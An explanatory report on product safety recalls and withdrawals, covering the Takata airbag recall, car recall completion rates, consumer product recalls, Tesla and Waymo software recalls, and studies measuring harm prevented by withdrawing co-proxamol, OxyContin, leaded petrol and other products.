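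When a carmaker determines that its cars have a safety defect, it must send NHTSA a report that identifies the cars, summarises the problem and sets out a plan for a free repair. To find the owners, most carmakers buy registration data from companies that collect it from the states, and add any phone numbers and email addresses their dealers hold, according to NHTSA's *Improving Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates* (2026). Some states record several addresses for an owner, and the data companies use algorithms to choose among them, which may choose an old one.

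The carmaker must write to owners by first-class mail within 60 days of its report to NHTSA. If it has no repair to offer by then, it sends an interim letter about the danger and a second letter when the parts are ready. In January 2025 NHTSA proposed requiring electronic notices as well.

The owner takes the car to a franchised dealer, an independent business that may not have the part in stock. Every quarter for two years, and then once a year for three years, the carmaker tells NHTSA how many cars it has repaired, how many were inspected and needed no repair, how many were exported, scrapped or stolen, and how many owners it could not reach. If repairs lag, NHTSA can require the carmaker to write to the owners again.

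*Vehicle Safety* (2024), a report by Congress's audit office, GAO, points out that federal law does not require owners to have recalled cars repaired. Companies may not rent out cars with an open recall, but the ban on sales covers only new cars. A dealer can legally sell a used car with an open recall to a buyer who may never have received a recall letter.

Fewer recalled cars are repaired when parts arrive late. NHTSA's *Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates* (2025) reports a completion rate of roughly 67% when the carmaker offers a repair within 60 days of its defect report, and roughly 45% when owners wait a year or more. The longest wait was 911 days. Other differences between the recalls may explain some of the gap, but delay is still among the three best predictors of completion in NHTSA's statistical model, along with the age of the cars and the manufacturer.

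### What the completion rate counts

NHTSA calculates the rate for each recall as follows:

Completion rate = cars repaired / (cars recalled − cars exported, stolen, scrapped or otherwise unavailable)

Cars that were inspected and needed no repair count as repaired. NHTSA bases its comparisons on the fifth quarterly report, about 15 months after the repair became available, and gives large recalls more weight than small ones.

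Subtracting unavailable cars can raise the completion rate considerably. Suppose a carmaker recalls 100,000 cars, repairs 60,000 and reports 15,000 as scrapped or otherwise unavailable. The completion rate is 60,000 / 85,000, or 71%. If half of those 15,000 cars are still on the road, the true rate is 65%. One organisation told NHTSA that as many as half of the vehicles in transit ended up wrongly labelled as unreachable. NHTSA cannot check the carmakers' figures for repairs or for unavailable cars.

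The rate also doesn't show how dangerous the unrepaired cars are. NHTSA does not grade recalls by risk, so an incorrect tire-pressure label counts the same as a fuel leak. Carmakers don't break their totals down by model year, so NHTSA has to classify a whole recall by the oldest car in it. A recall of 99,000 new cars and 1,000 old ones therefore counts as a recall of old cars.

GAO cites a completion rate of 69% for passenger vehicles recalled in 2018, from NHTSA's *Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates Report* (2021). NHTSA's later figures show little or no improvement. Its 2025 report gave a rate of 61% for the major carmakers across recalls from 2010 to 2022, with a low of 52% in 2015 and a high of 69% in 2022. In April 2026 the agency gave an average of 65.8% for recalls from 2012 to 2022. This isn't evidence of a rise from 61%, because the average covers different years and may include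 repairs made after the fifth quarter.

Age matters far more than the type of vehicle:

| Age of the oldest vehicle in the recall | Recalls in 2018 | Recalls in 2022 | All recalls, 2018–2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–3 years | 88.9% | 81.0% | 84.1% |
| 4–9 years | 65.7% | 66.2% | 62.6% |
| 10 years or more | 40.4% | 31.4% | 34.2% |

In the 2021 report, the rates for 2018 recalls were 72% for SUVs and minivans, 71% for passenger cars, 69% for light trucks and 66% for recalls that covered several types of vehicle. The 2025 report has no breakdown by vehicle type.

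The overall completion rate was as high in 2022 as in any year since 2010, although the rates for the newest and oldest groups of cars were lower than in 2018. An overall rate depends heavily on which cars need repair that year. Mazda's rate for 2015, for example, was about 7%, mainly because one large recall covered very old cars.

In NHTSA's 2021 model, each extra year of a car's age reduced the odds of repair, meaning the number of repaired cars for each unrepaired one, by 23%. A recall with 80% completion has odds of 4 to 1. If its cars were five years older, the odds would be 4 × 0.77⁵, or about 1.1 to 1, which is a completion rate of 52%. If they were ten years older, the rate would be 23%. NHTSA warned that its data could not separate the effect of a car's age from that of other things that change with it, such as who owns the car and whether it is under warranty.

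### Old cars and wrong addresses

The first owner of a car usually takes it back to the dealer for servicing and warranty repairs, and the dealer can do the recall repair during the same visit. Later owners tend to use independent garages, or bought the car privately and have never dealt with the manufacturer.

Owner lists also go out of date quickly. John Buretta was the independent monitor of the Takata airbag recall, the largest in US history. In *Update on the State of the Takata Airbag Recalls* (2020), he reported that 20% to 30% of the ownership records for older unrepaired cars change in a year. If a quarter of the records changed each year and a carmaker never updated its list, fewer than a third would still be correct after four years. According to NHTSA, when two carmakers in the Takata recall found a new address for a car, the car had a new owner 73% of the time.

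Finding owners gets harder as a recall goes on, because the people with correct addresses tend to respond early. Buretta found that once carmakers had repaired about 60% of the Takata cars, even frequently updated registration data was wrong for about half of the rest. Utility bills, insurance records and garage records helped the monitor's team find the correct owner in up to 45% of later visits.

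Even a notice sent to the correct address doesn't always lead to a repair. According to GAO, owners weigh the danger against the trouble of getting the repair, and some think they will have to pay for it. GAO also reports that owners of older cars tend to have lower incomes and less education, and are less likely to read English well. Owners who move frequently may not update their registration. The people who drive the oldest cars are therefore among the hardest to reach, and many of them would find it especially hard to go a day without a car.

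### The Takata airbags

An airbag inflator is a small metal canister of propellant, which burns within milliseconds of a crash and fills the bag with gas. Takata, a Japanese supplier, used ammonium nitrate, which produces a lot of gas but changes crystal structure and volume with temperature. Takata added a stabiliser to limit this, but did not put a drying agent in most of the inflators. Over years of hot days and cooler nights, moisture and repeated heating damaged the pressed tablets of propellant. Damaged tablets burn too fast, and the pressure can burst the canister and drive metal fragments through the bag into the driver or passenger.

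The fault develops slowly, so an inflator may leave the factory in good condition and become dangerous a decade later. Honda first recalled about 4,000 cars in November 2008, some months before the first US death. The recalls later grew to cover about 67 million inflators in the United States, in cars from 19 manufacturers, and more than 100 million vehicles worldwide. By early 2026 NHTSA had confirmed 28 deaths in the United States, at least 20 of them in Honda and Acura vehicles, and at least 400 injuries.

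No supplier could make tens of millions of new inflators at once, so in November 2015 NHTSA took control of the order in which owners would get them. It eventually sorted the cars into 12 priority groups by age and exposure to sustained heat and humidity, so that an old car in Florida came before a newer one in Minnesota. Repairs for the last two groups did not have to start until 2020. The most dangerous inflators were in certain Hondas and Acuras from 2001 to 2003, and as many as half of those tested burst.

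Repairs were slow to begin with:

| Date | Recalled by then | Repaired by then |
|---|---|---|
| November 2014 | Almost 8 million vehicles | About 6% |
| October 2015 | 23.4 million airbags | 22.5% |
| March 2018 | About 50 million inflators | About 21 million (42%) |
| December 2020 | About 67 million inflators | About 50 million (75%), including those otherwise accounted for |

The 2014 figure comes from Claims Journal's *Only 6% of Cars Recalled for Airbags Repaired* (2014), the 2015 figure from *Takata Recall Update* on Cars.com, the 2018 figure from Claims Journal (2018), and the 2020 figure from Buretta. The shares are not strictly comparable, since the recall kept growing while repairs went on. The 2020 total, for instance, included about 6 million General Motors inflators that NHTSA had only just added. Completion had reached 79% among the first ten priority groups.

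That is a very high rate for cars of this age. Buretta estimated that similar recalls typically stall at about 60%. Eighteen months after the Takata campaigns began, they were well ahead of other recalls of equally old cars. Carmakers had started to contact owners at least monthly by post, phone, email and social media, in Spanish as well as English. They assigned staff to individual cars, sent mechanics to people's homes and offered free towing, loan cars and sometimes cash.

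Buretta credited the combination of these measures, and no one has measured the effect of each separately. The measures also depended on legal orders and publicity that few recalls will have. Even so, some carmakers repaired few cars at first. Mercedes-Benz had repaired 12% of its Takata cars by the fifth quarterly report, compared with 70% in its other recalls.

People continued to die while the recalls were under way. In December 2020, Buretta put the number of US deaths at 18. The count had risen to 27 by GAO's January 2024 report and to 28 by February 2026. More than a third of the known deaths were added to the count after carmakers had dealt with about three quarters of the inflators, though some may have been confirmed long after the crash. The hazard grows with age, which the simple model of averted harm leaves out, so each inflator left in 2026 is probably more dangerous than it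 was when the recalls began.

CARFAX's *225,000 More Vehicles Receive "Do Not Drive" Warning for Takata Airbags* (2026) reported more than 5 million US vehicles with defective Takata airbags in February 2026. Dealership Guy's *Nearly 5 million vehicles need Takata airbags replaced* gives a later CARFAX count of 4.8 million, down from 6 million two years before. At that pace, none would be left in about eight years, though many will probably be scrapped rather than repaired.

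Stellantis, which owns Chrysler, had repaired about 95% of its recalled vehicles by February 2026, according to WHMI's *Stellantis Issues 'Do Not Drive' Alert for 225,000 Older US Vehicles* (2026). It told the owners of the remaining 225,000 to stop driving them.

In the United States such a warning is only advice. Bouchard reports in *40 Percent of Vehicles with Takata Airbags in Canada* that French authorities ordered some 800,000 unrepaired cars off the road after an inflator killed a woman in her Citroën. Eric Green, the trustee of the fund that compensates US victims, proposed something closer to the French approach. In a letter of 1 December 2026, he asked the states to refuse to renew a car's registration or transfer its title until the owner has had the airbag replaced, according to ClubAlfa's *Takata, millions of "ticking timebombs" are still on US roads*. This would reach resold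 cars, since every legal buyer has to register. It would also take cars away from people who can't easily get to a dealer, unless carmakers send mechanics to them.

A replacement does not always end the danger either. Early on, some carmakers fitted new Takata inflators of the same type, which were safe for some years but would later need replacing too. Inflators with a drying agent were supposed to last, but in March 2019 Honda recalled about 1.1 million vehicles because replacement inflators of this kind could also burst, according to CollisionWeek.

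In November 2026 Honda and Toyota recalled another 1.6 million vehicles whose inflators contain a drying agent. *Honda, Toyota recall 1.6 million vehicles over Takata airbag rupture risk* (2026) reports that none of these inflators had burst, but tests and computer models had shown signs that the propellant was breaking down. All 28 US deaths involved inflators without a drying agent, so this time the carmakers acted before anyone was hurt. Owners will still have to wait for repairs, because Toyota expects replacement parts in early 2027 and Honda has given no date, according to Potter in *Honda And Toyota Recall 1.6 Million Vehicles Over Takata Airbag Risk*.

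### Products without a register

Owners don't register household goods such as toasters with the state, so for most of these products the company can only publish a recall notice and hope that owners see it. Some shops can trace buyers through loyalty cards or online orders. US law also requires makers of cots, high chairs and similar infant products to include a registration card, but many parents never return it.

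At a workshop in July 2017, CPSC staff reported that companies had corrected about 65% of all the units they recalled, but only about 6% of the units that consumers already had. The overall rate is much higher because it includes stock in warehouses and shops, which a company can find easily. If both figures count individual units, at least 63% of the recalled units must still have been with manufacturers, distributors and shops, because otherwise the total could not have reached 65% even if companies had corrected all of that stock. The overall rate is therefore a poor measure of how many dangerous products remain in people's homes.

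The 6% probably understates how many people dealt with the dangerous products. Someone who hears that a $15 lamp is dangerous may throw it away without telling the company, and many people will have thrown theirs away before the recall. Similarly, about 40% of the vehicles affected by the Takata recalls in Canada officially remain unrepaired, but Transport Canada told Bouchard that this is "likely highly overestimated", since carmakers go by the last known registration and many of the cars may have been scrapped. Still, even if people had dealt with five times as many units as the 6% indicates, 70% of the units in homes would not have been dealt with.

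Fisher-Price began selling the Rock 'n Play, a sloping infant sleeper, in 2009 and sold about 4.7 million. The company recalled it in April 2019, after more than 30 babies had died in it, some after rolling from their backs onto their sides or stomachs. Owners could get a full cash refund if they had owned the sleeper for six months or less, and a voucher otherwise. Parents whose children had outgrown it had little reason to respond, and a sleeper stored in the attic could later go to a relative or second-hand buyer for another baby.

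In January 2023 CPSC and Fisher-Price announced the recall a second time. Since the first announcement, people had reported about 70 more deaths, at least eight of which happened after the recall. Ubirata Online's *'Do Not Drive' warning issued for some vehicles with recalled Takata airbags* (2026), a reposted television report, gives the same figures and adds that, according to a House Oversight report, the company and CPSC had known of deaths and injuries as early as 2012.

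Most of the 70 deaths appear to have happened before April 2019 but come to light only afterwards. If so, when Fisher-Price and CPSC decided on the recall, they knew of about a third of the deaths that had already occurred. The eight later deaths are a minimum count of those involving unreturned sleepers, since nobody has to report a death to CPSC merely because a recalled product was involved. Even so, the recall ended sales, and an unknown number of parents stopped using sleepers they never sent back.

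### Repairs sent to the car

A manufacturer may be able to fix a fault in a car's software over a wireless connection while the car is parked at the owner's home. NHTSA officials told GAO that these recalls have "very high completion rates" because owners have to do very little. Wrong addresses, missing parts and distant dealers matter much less, and the manufacturer can see which cars have installed the update. These recalls were still a small share of all recalls in early 2024, but the share was growing.

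Remote updates can introduce a fault just as quickly. In October 2021 Tesla sent a test version of its driver-assistance software to volunteers, and some of their cars began to give false collision warnings or brake for no reason. Tesla rolled the software back to the earlier version within about a day, then sent out a corrected one. For a mechanical part, just writing the letters to owners would have taken longer. Tesla later filed a recall for 11,704 cars.

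In December 2023 Tesla recalled about 2 million cars, nearly all those it had sold in the United States, because of Autopilot. Autopilot's Autosteer feature keeps the car in its lane while the driver remains responsible. NHTSA had been investigating since August 2021, after a series of Teslas on Autopilot hit parked emergency vehicles, and it concluded that the system did too little to keep drivers attentive. Tesla disagreed with the analysis but agreed to the recall. It sent out a software update that made warnings more prominent, added checks when a driver switched Autosteer on away from a motorway, and suspended Autosteer for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention.

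Tesla could reach almost all of these cars within weeks, so the recall was a success by the usual measure, but NHTSA doubted that the repair worked. When it closed the original investigation in April 2024, NHTSA reported that it had reviewed 956 crashes and found at least 13 fatal ones in which drivers' foreseeable misuse of the system apparently played a part. The same week, it opened an inquiry into the recall itself. Cars with the new software had crashed, and NHTSA's own tests had raised concerns. Owners also had to opt in to part of the remedy and could undo it.

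In May 2024 NHTSA told Tesla that it knew of 20 crashes in updated cars. That number does not show whether the update helped, because two million cars cover so many miles that some would crash even with a perfect remedy. To judge the update, the agency would need the rate of such crashes per mile driven on Autopilot before and after it, for similar roads and drivers. Engineers can test a repaired part on a bench, but a repair meant to change drivers' behaviour has to be tested on the road, which takes time.

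In October 2025 NHTSA opened another investigation, covering nearly 2.9 million Teslas, into reports that cars using Full Self-Driving, Tesla's more advanced system, had run red lights or driven into oncoming lanes. In January 2026 Tesla stopped including Autosteer as standard on new cars in the United States. Cars already sold with Autosteer kept it, so the change was closer to a market withdrawal than to a recall.

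Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, doesn't have to persuade any owners. It operates the fleet, its cars return to its own depots, and no driver can turn a safety feature off. Its first recalls were all for software:

| Recall announced | Vehicles | Fault |
|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | 444 | Misjudged the path of a pickup truck under tow; two cars hit the same truck |
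| June 2024 | 672 | Hit a wooden utility pole in an alley |
| May 2025 | 1,212 | Hit gates, chains and similar barriers |
| December 2025 | 3,067 | Drove past stopped school buses |

Waymo had updated its whole fleet before it announced the recalls over the towed truck, the barriers and the school buses, so completion was effectively 100% when the public heard of them. The update for the barriers was in place by the end of December 2024, more than four months before the announcement. The vehicles were safer in the meantime than they would have been under a recall that notified owners by mail, but outsiders had less chance to question the repair before Waymo installed it.

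Waymo's school bus recall raised the same doubt as Tesla's. In the US, cars must stop when a school bus puts out its stop sign, because children may be crossing. NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2025, after a video from Atlanta showed a Waymo car driving round a bus with its sign out. By late November, the school district in Austin, Texas, had counted 19 illegal passes by Waymo cars since the start of the school year, and it reported that some had happened after Waymo changed the software to prevent them. In January 2026 the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but can't order recalls, began its own inquiry.

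A single operator can also stop its cars while it works on a better repair, which no carmaker can do with cars that belong to 2 million private owners. Cruise, then General Motors' driverless-taxi company, took its whole US fleet off the road in October 2023, weeks after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco. When the Austin school district asked Waymo only to keep its cars off the streets during school bus pickup and drop-off hours until it had fixed the problem, Waymo refused.

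## How much harm recalls, withdrawals and bans have prevented

A completion rate measures the share of products that have been repaired or returned, not how many injuries this prevented. To work that out, researchers need to know how many people the product would have hurt if nobody had acted. Regulators will not run a randomized experiment to find out, because it would mean leaving a dangerous product with half of its users.

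Researchers mostly compare injury figures from before and after a recall, withdrawal or ban. This can overstate the benefit if injuries were already falling, or hide it if something else was pushing them up. Users also switch to other products, which may cause injuries of their own.

Many effects are also too small to detect. If a recall prevents seven injuries a year, as in the simple model of averted harm, nobody would notice the drop among 1,000 similar injuries with other causes.

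Researchers often use weak methods even where better ones are available. According to *Methods for Measuring Impact of Medicines Regulatory Interventions*, a systematic review, about 52% of evaluations only described the figures, with or without a significance test, and 31% used the stronger design described below. *Unintended impact of pharmacovigilance regulatory interventions* (Lasys, 2023) found that only a quarter of publications reported unintended effects. *Postmarket Safety Communication for Protection of Public Health* (Bhasale, 2020) notes that the FDA lacks data showing that its safety actions work.

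### Co-proxamol in England and Wales

Co-proxamol was a prescription painkiller that combined paracetamol with an opioid, dextropropoxyphene. A fatal dose was not much larger than a normal one, and between 1997 and 1999 people in England and Wales used it in 766 suicides, about a fifth of all suicides by drug poisoning. In January 2005 the UK's drug-safety committee announced a staged withdrawal. Doctors were to stop prescribing co-proxamol to new patients and move existing ones to other painkillers by the end of 2007.

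The withdrawal of co-proxamol is unusually easy to study because coroners record which drug killed a person. *Six-Year Follow-Up of Impact of Co-proxamol Withdrawal in England and Wales* (Hawton, Bergen and colleagues, 2012) uses data on prescriptions and deaths in each of the 28 quarters before the announcement and the 24 after it. It includes only deaths from a single drug, with or without alcohol.

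Their method, an interrupted time series, fits one line to the figures before the announcement and lets both the level and the slope change afterwards. In its standard form the model is:

Y = a + b·t + c·A + d·A·(t − 28) + error

Y is the number of deaths in quarter t, and A is 0 before the announcement and 1 after it. The old trend is b, the immediate jump is c, and the change in slope is d. Extending the old line, a + b·t, gives the deaths expected without the withdrawal, so the effect in any later quarter is c + d·(t − 28). Hawton and colleagues reported the effect at the midpoint of the six years, which is also the average effect when the lines are straight. They corrected for the similarity between neighbouring quarters, which would otherwise make the result look more certain than it is.

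| Per quarter, 2005–2010 | Expected without the withdrawal | Estimated with it | Change (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prescriptions for co-proxamol | 1,018,000 | 482,000 | −536,000 (−941,000 to −130,000) |
| Deaths from co-proxamol | 40 | 15 | −25 (−38 to −12) |
| Deaths from seven other painkillers | 55 | 63 | +8 (−7 to +24) |
| Suicides by any method | 1,129 | 1,140 | +11 (−81 to +104) |

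The poisoning deaths in the table include accidents. A fall of 25 deaths a quarter over 24 quarters comes to about 600 fewer deaths, and multiplying the interval by 24 gives a range of roughly 290 to 910. About 500 of those 600 would have been suicides or deaths where the coroner could not establish intent.

The time series allows for the decline in co-proxamol deaths before the withdrawal, from 309 in 1998 to 230 in 2004. A simple before-and-after comparison would ignore that decline and give twice as many deaths prevented. Co-proxamol killed an average of 271 people a year from 1998 to 2004, and 369 in total over the next six years. If deaths had stayed at the old average, the withdrawal would have prevented about 1,250.

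Doctors prescribed more of the other painkillers, especially paracetamol and co-codamol, a mixture of paracetamol and codeine. Prescriptions for the alternatives, excluding anti-inflammatory drugs such as ibuprofen, were 15% higher than expected. Some of the increase was unrelated to co-proxamol, because doctors were also prescribing fewer anti-inflammatories after the alarm over Vioxx and similar drugs.

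Hawton and colleagues found no significant rise in deaths from the other painkillers, but the confidence interval allows up to 24 extra deaths a quarter, which would cancel nearly all of the gain. If the central estimate of eight extra deaths a quarter is right, the withdrawal prevented about 400 painkiller deaths rather than 600. A large switch to other painkillers is unlikely, because deaths from co-codamol and codeine had started rising well before 2005, and none of the seven drugs showed a significant change in level or trend at the announcement.

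Suicides overall did not fall, but the study could hardly have detected the effect in that total. The expected reduction was 21 suicides a quarter, under 2% of the total, and the uncertainty interval for the change extends more than 80 suicides on either side of zero. The recession that began in 2008 may also have increased suicides. Hawton and colleagues could not test whether some people turned to methods other than poisoning, though they thought a large shift unlikely.

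Similar results elsewhere make a coincidence less plausible. Ireland withdrew the drug all at once in January 2006. *Use of analgesics in intentional drug overdose presentations to hospital* (Corcoran, Reulbach and colleagues, 2010) reports that hospitals saw 84% fewer overdoses involving it over the next three years than in the three years before. Sales of other prescription compound painkillers rose 48% between 2005 and 2006. The paper also cites a 62% fall in deaths from dextropropoxyphene in Sweden, where regulators only restricted prescribing.

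### OxyContin and heroin

Withdrawing a product saves few lives if its users switch to something just as deadly. OxyContin, a slow-release opioid painkiller made by Purdue Pharma, was widely misused in the United States, often by people who crushed the tablets to get the whole dose at once. In August 2010 Purdue stopped shipping the original tablets and replaced them with tablets that were hard to crush. In 2013 the FDA determined that Purdue had withdrawn the original for safety reasons, a finding that kept generic copies of it off the market.

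After OxyContin was reformulated, many people who had misused it switched to heroin. US deaths involving heroin rose from 3,036 in 2010 to 10,574 in 2014. In *How the Reformulation of OxyContin Ignited the Heroin Epidemic* (2019), the economists William Evans, Ethan Lieber and Patrick Power found that heroin deaths began climbing the month after the reformulation, and climbed faster in places where heroin and prescription opioids had been easier to get. They estimated that each prescription opioid death the reformulation prevented was replaced by a heroin death, so the combined total did not fall.

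Heroin was also getting cheaper and easier to find in these years, and states were restricting opioid prescriptions. Both changes could also have contributed to the rise in deaths. Comparing places addresses part of this problem, because a nationwide change in heroin supply would not by itself explain why deaths rose most where people had been misusing more prescription opioids. The comparison can't rule out that dealers expanded first into those places. Even so, counting only deaths from prescription opioids would have made the withdrawal look like a success.

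The substitutes probably explain most of the difference from co-proxamol. Doctors usually switched British patients from co-proxamol to a painkiller that was less dangerous in overdose, while Americans dependent on OxyContin could buy a stronger and less predictable drug on the street.

Withdrawing a medicine can also harm patients when no good substitute exists. *Impact of medicines' permanent withdrawals on patients* (Roffiaen, 2023), a presentation on behalf of French patients' associations, links the loss of two bladder cancer treatments from the French market to surgical removal of patients' bladders. It does not give the number of operations, so the size of this harm is unknown.

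### An estimate for six European medicines

In *Quantitative Measurement of the Direct Public Health Impact of Medicines Withdrawals*, Lane, Lynn and Shakir (2024) tried to estimate how much harm the withdrawal of several drugs had prevented, using the same method for each. They studied six medicines that companies withdrew, or whose approval regulators revoked, in France, Germany or the UK between 2012 and 2016. They handled three suspended medicines separately.

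For each drug, they counted users in databases of patient records and multiplied by the risk of the side effect that led to its removal:

Reactions avoided per year = patients exposed per year × absolute risk of the reaction

In the German database, for example, 23,656 patients a year took domperidone, a drug for nausea. Published studies report a 0.7% risk of heart problems, so the calculation gives 166 cases avoided a year. *How can evidence-based medicine (EBM) methodology support drug withdrawals?* (Lane, 2022) gives a total of 3,020 avoided reactions a year by adding the results for the six medicines across all three databases, although Lane and colleagues warn against combining countries.

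Slightly more than half of the total (1,559 cases) is severe low blood pressure from one sedative, meprobamate. Lane and colleagues used a risk of 41%, but the regulators were worried about overdoses. The 41% is probably the risk among patients who had already overdosed, because a drug that made two in five ordinary users severely ill is unlikely to have stayed on sale since 1955. Without meprobamate, the total is about 1,460.

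The method also counts reactions that would have happened without the drug. Lane and colleagues put the risk of cancer at 7.6% for people who used calcitonin, a nasal spray for weak bones, and calculated that withdrawing it avoided 29 cancers a year in the British database. But some of these patients, who were mostly older, would have developed cancer anyway. The EMA's 2012 review found that cancer was 2.4 percentage points more common with the spray than with a placebo, which would mean about nine cancers avoided a year.

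Lane and colleagues checked the British figures with a second method, based on relative risks, and most of the results were close. The check isn't independent, because it used the same published studies. For liver damage from a cholesterol drug, it produced an estimate of 29 cases avoided a year, more than the roughly 14 cases a year that the database recorded from all causes.

The national numbers could be much higher, because the databases cover only some of each country's patients and the French and British ones leave out hospital prescriptions. But the calculation also leaves out any harm from whatever patients took instead. Lane and colleagues present it as a test of a method, and its total is not a reliable count of prevented harm.

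### Vehicle recalls and accidents

Car crashes have many causes and police reports rarely identify a defect, so researchers have to look for the effect of recalls across entire vehicle models. Bae and Benítez-Silva (2011), in *Do vehicle recalls reduce the number of accidents?*, combined US data on individual drivers' accidents with recall data. The accident data included different drivers each year, so they grouped drivers by vehicle model and followed the groups over time, a design called a synthetic panel.

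Benitez-Silva and Bae estimated that a 10% increase in a vehicle model's recall rate reduces its accidents by between 0.78% and 1.6%. The effect was stronger for recalls classed as hazardous and for accidents with injuries, and much weaker for accidents that only damaged property. Models with higher repair rates also had fewer accidents in the following years. In an earlier version of the paper (2005), they had estimated the main effect at around 2%.

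The pattern fits what recalls should do if they work, but the size of the effect is hard to believe. In a survey of crashes from 2005 to 2007, NHTSA assigned the critical reason, the last failure before the crash, to the vehicle in only about 2% of cases. Suppose 20% of a model's cars are under recall and that share rises by a tenth, to 22%. If the additional cars crash as often as the others, they account for about 2% of the model's accidents. They would have to avoid between 39% and 80% of their accidents to cut the model's total by 0.78% to 1.6%. Even if the share rose by ten percentage points, the additional cars would have to avoid 8% to 16% of their accidents.

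NHTSA's 2% may be too low, since its investigators mostly inspected the vehicles from the outside. Drivers may also take more care once they know about a fault. In *The effects of automobile recalls on the severity of accidents* (2013), the same two economists found that injuries became steadily less severe during the first year after a recall of a new model, and attributed this partly to repairs and partly to more careful driving.

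The estimate may also overstate how well repairs work, because owners who respond to recall letters are probably more careful drivers in general. If a carmaker recalls a model after an unusually bad year, accidents would also tend to fall back towards normal without any repair.

Studying a specific injury avoids part of this problem. The Highway Loss Data Institute, a US organisation that analyses insurance claims, examined fires in cars that had not crashed. Its *Noncrash fire safety recall losses* (2017) covers more than 870 million insured vehicle years (one vehicle insured for one year counts as one) and 200,000 claims. The analysts compared models that had a fire-related recall with models that did not, allowing for differences such as age and location.

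Fire claims were 19% more frequent in the affected car models than in unrecalled ones before the recall, and 11% more frequent afterwards. For motorcycles, the excess fell from 32% to 15%. The recalls therefore appear to have removed about two fifths of the excess fires in cars and about half in motorcycles. Bae and Benítez-Silva found an effect in the same direction.

The number of fires prevented is small. The overall claim rate was about 230 a year per million cars, so a drop from 19% to 11% above normal means about 18 fewer claims per million cars each year. A sceptic could reasonably ask whether this is worth the cost. Cato Institute's *Do auto recalls benefit public*, which argues that the car is seldom to blame for crashes, estimates that carmakers spend well over $12 billion a year in the United States on recalls and related repairs. But recalls also address hazards other than fire,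 and car fires can kill people who are not counted in the claims.

Part of the remaining 11% comes from cars that nobody repaired. The Highway Loss Data Institute cites an estimate that about a quarter of recalled cars go unrepaired. At that rate, the excess should have fallen to about 5% if every repair had fully worked. Some repairs may have failed, or these models may have had other, undiscovered faults. The analysts could not tell these explanations apart because they knew only which models had a recall, not which cars had the defect or the repair.

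### Leaded petrol

Oil companies began adding lead compounds to petrol in the 1920s to stop engines knocking. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued its first limits on lead in petrol in 1973. From the 1975 model year on, most new cars needed unleaded petrol because lead ruins catalytic converters. The EPA cut the permitted amount of lead by about 90% in 1985 and 1986, and a ban on leaded petrol for road vehicles took effect in January 1996.

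James Pirkle and colleagues at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention reported in 1994 that average blood lead in national samples of Americans aged 1 to 74 fell 78%, from 12.8 micrograms per decilitre in 1976–1980 to 2.8 in 1988–1991. Most of the benefit therefore came during the phase-down, before the ban.

Other sources of lead were disappearing too. Food companies stopped sealing cans with lead solder, and CPSC banned lead paint for household use in 1978. But blood lead had already fallen by 37% between 1976 and 1980, closely following the amount of lead used in petrol. An experiment in Italy gives more direct evidence of petrol's contribution. In the late 1970s, petrol sold around Turin contained lead with an unusual mix of isotopes, which researchers could recognise in people's blood. They estimated that about a quarter of the lead in the blood of the city's adults came from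 petrol. This was probably an underestimate, because food from other regions still carried petrol lead with the ordinary mix.

Blood lead measures exposure, which is closely linked to injury in children. Bruce Lanphear and colleagues pooled seven studies in 2005 and found that children with 10 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood scored 3.9 IQ points lower than children with 2.4, after allowing for differences in their families. If lead causes the gap, as most researchers believe, the phase-down raised the IQ of millions of children by several points each.

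Banning leaded petrol brought benefits quickly because cars burn petrol within weeks of its sale and lead leaves the blood within months, although the lead that settled in roadside soil is still there. Governments took much longer to act, and Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped only in 2021.

### Large effects and missing evidence

The strongest results come from products that caused a large and recognisable share of a particular harm. Co-proxamol deaths fell by about three fifths compared with the trend, and lead exposure fell by more. The evidence on cars supports a modest reduction in harm from specific defects, but not a noticeable reduction in total crashes. These cases probably overstate how well withdrawals work in general, because researchers are more likely to study an action when they expect to find an effect.

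Onakpoya and colleagues counted 462 withdrawn medicines, but only a few of them have had a study that measured deaths or injuries before and after withdrawal. The evidence is especially poor for drugs that raise the risk of a common disease. For example, the well-known estimates for Vioxx are of the heart disease it caused while on sale. But the number of cases prevented by its withdrawal depends on how long patients would have kept taking it and what they took instead.

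The harm that recalls prevent is even harder to measure for household goods. Hospitals may record that a heater burned someone without noting the brand, and nobody knows how many recalled units remain in use, so a fall in reported injuries could mean that owners responded to the recall or that the product wore out. Contaminated food poses a similar problem, because an outbreak may end once people have eaten the bad batch, even if the company never recalled it.

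## Products whose harm outlasts their withdrawal

The end of leaded petrol brought benefits quickly, but other products keep causing harm for decades after the last sale. The injury may have happened before anyone noticed it, or the product may be inside a patient's body. A substance may persist in the air or in buildings, and a living product may reproduce or mix with others. Removing some of these products would do more harm than leaving them in place.

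### Diethylstilbestrol

Doctors prescribed diethylstilbestrol (DES), a synthetic oestrogen, to pregnant women from 1940, mainly to prevent miscarriage. In 1953 William Dieckmann and colleagues in Chicago published a trial of about 1,600 women in which those on DES had no fewer miscarriages than those on a placebo, but doctors went on prescribing it for another 18 years.

In the late 1960s, doctors in Boston noticed several cases of vaginal adenocarcinoma in girls and young women, a cancer they had hardly ever seen at that age. Arthur Herbst, Howard Ulfelder and David Poskanzer compared eight of these patients with 32 women born at the same hospitals at about the same time. Seven of the eight patients' mothers had taken DES while pregnant, and none of the 32 other mothers had. The researchers published the result in April 1971, and in November the FDA told doctors not to prescribe DES in pregnancy.

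The patients were between 15 and 22 years old, so the cancer had appeared roughly two decades after their mothers took DES tablets. With thalidomide, the gap was a few months. Daughters born in early 1972, among the last whom DES could have affected, would have reached the same ages around 1990. The FDA's warning protected later pregnancies, but neither it nor a recall could help these daughters, because their mothers had already taken the tablets.

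Exposed daughters have a very high relative risk of clear-cell adenocarcinoma of the vagina, but their absolute risk is low. *Environment and gynaecologic cancers* cites a study of 4,536 exposed daughters, three of whom developed the cancer. That is 40.7 times the number expected from general population rates (95% confidence interval 13.1 to 126.2), but the expected number was only about 0.07. The rate in the study was about 1 in 1,500, and the usual estimate is about 1 in 1,000 by the age of 34.

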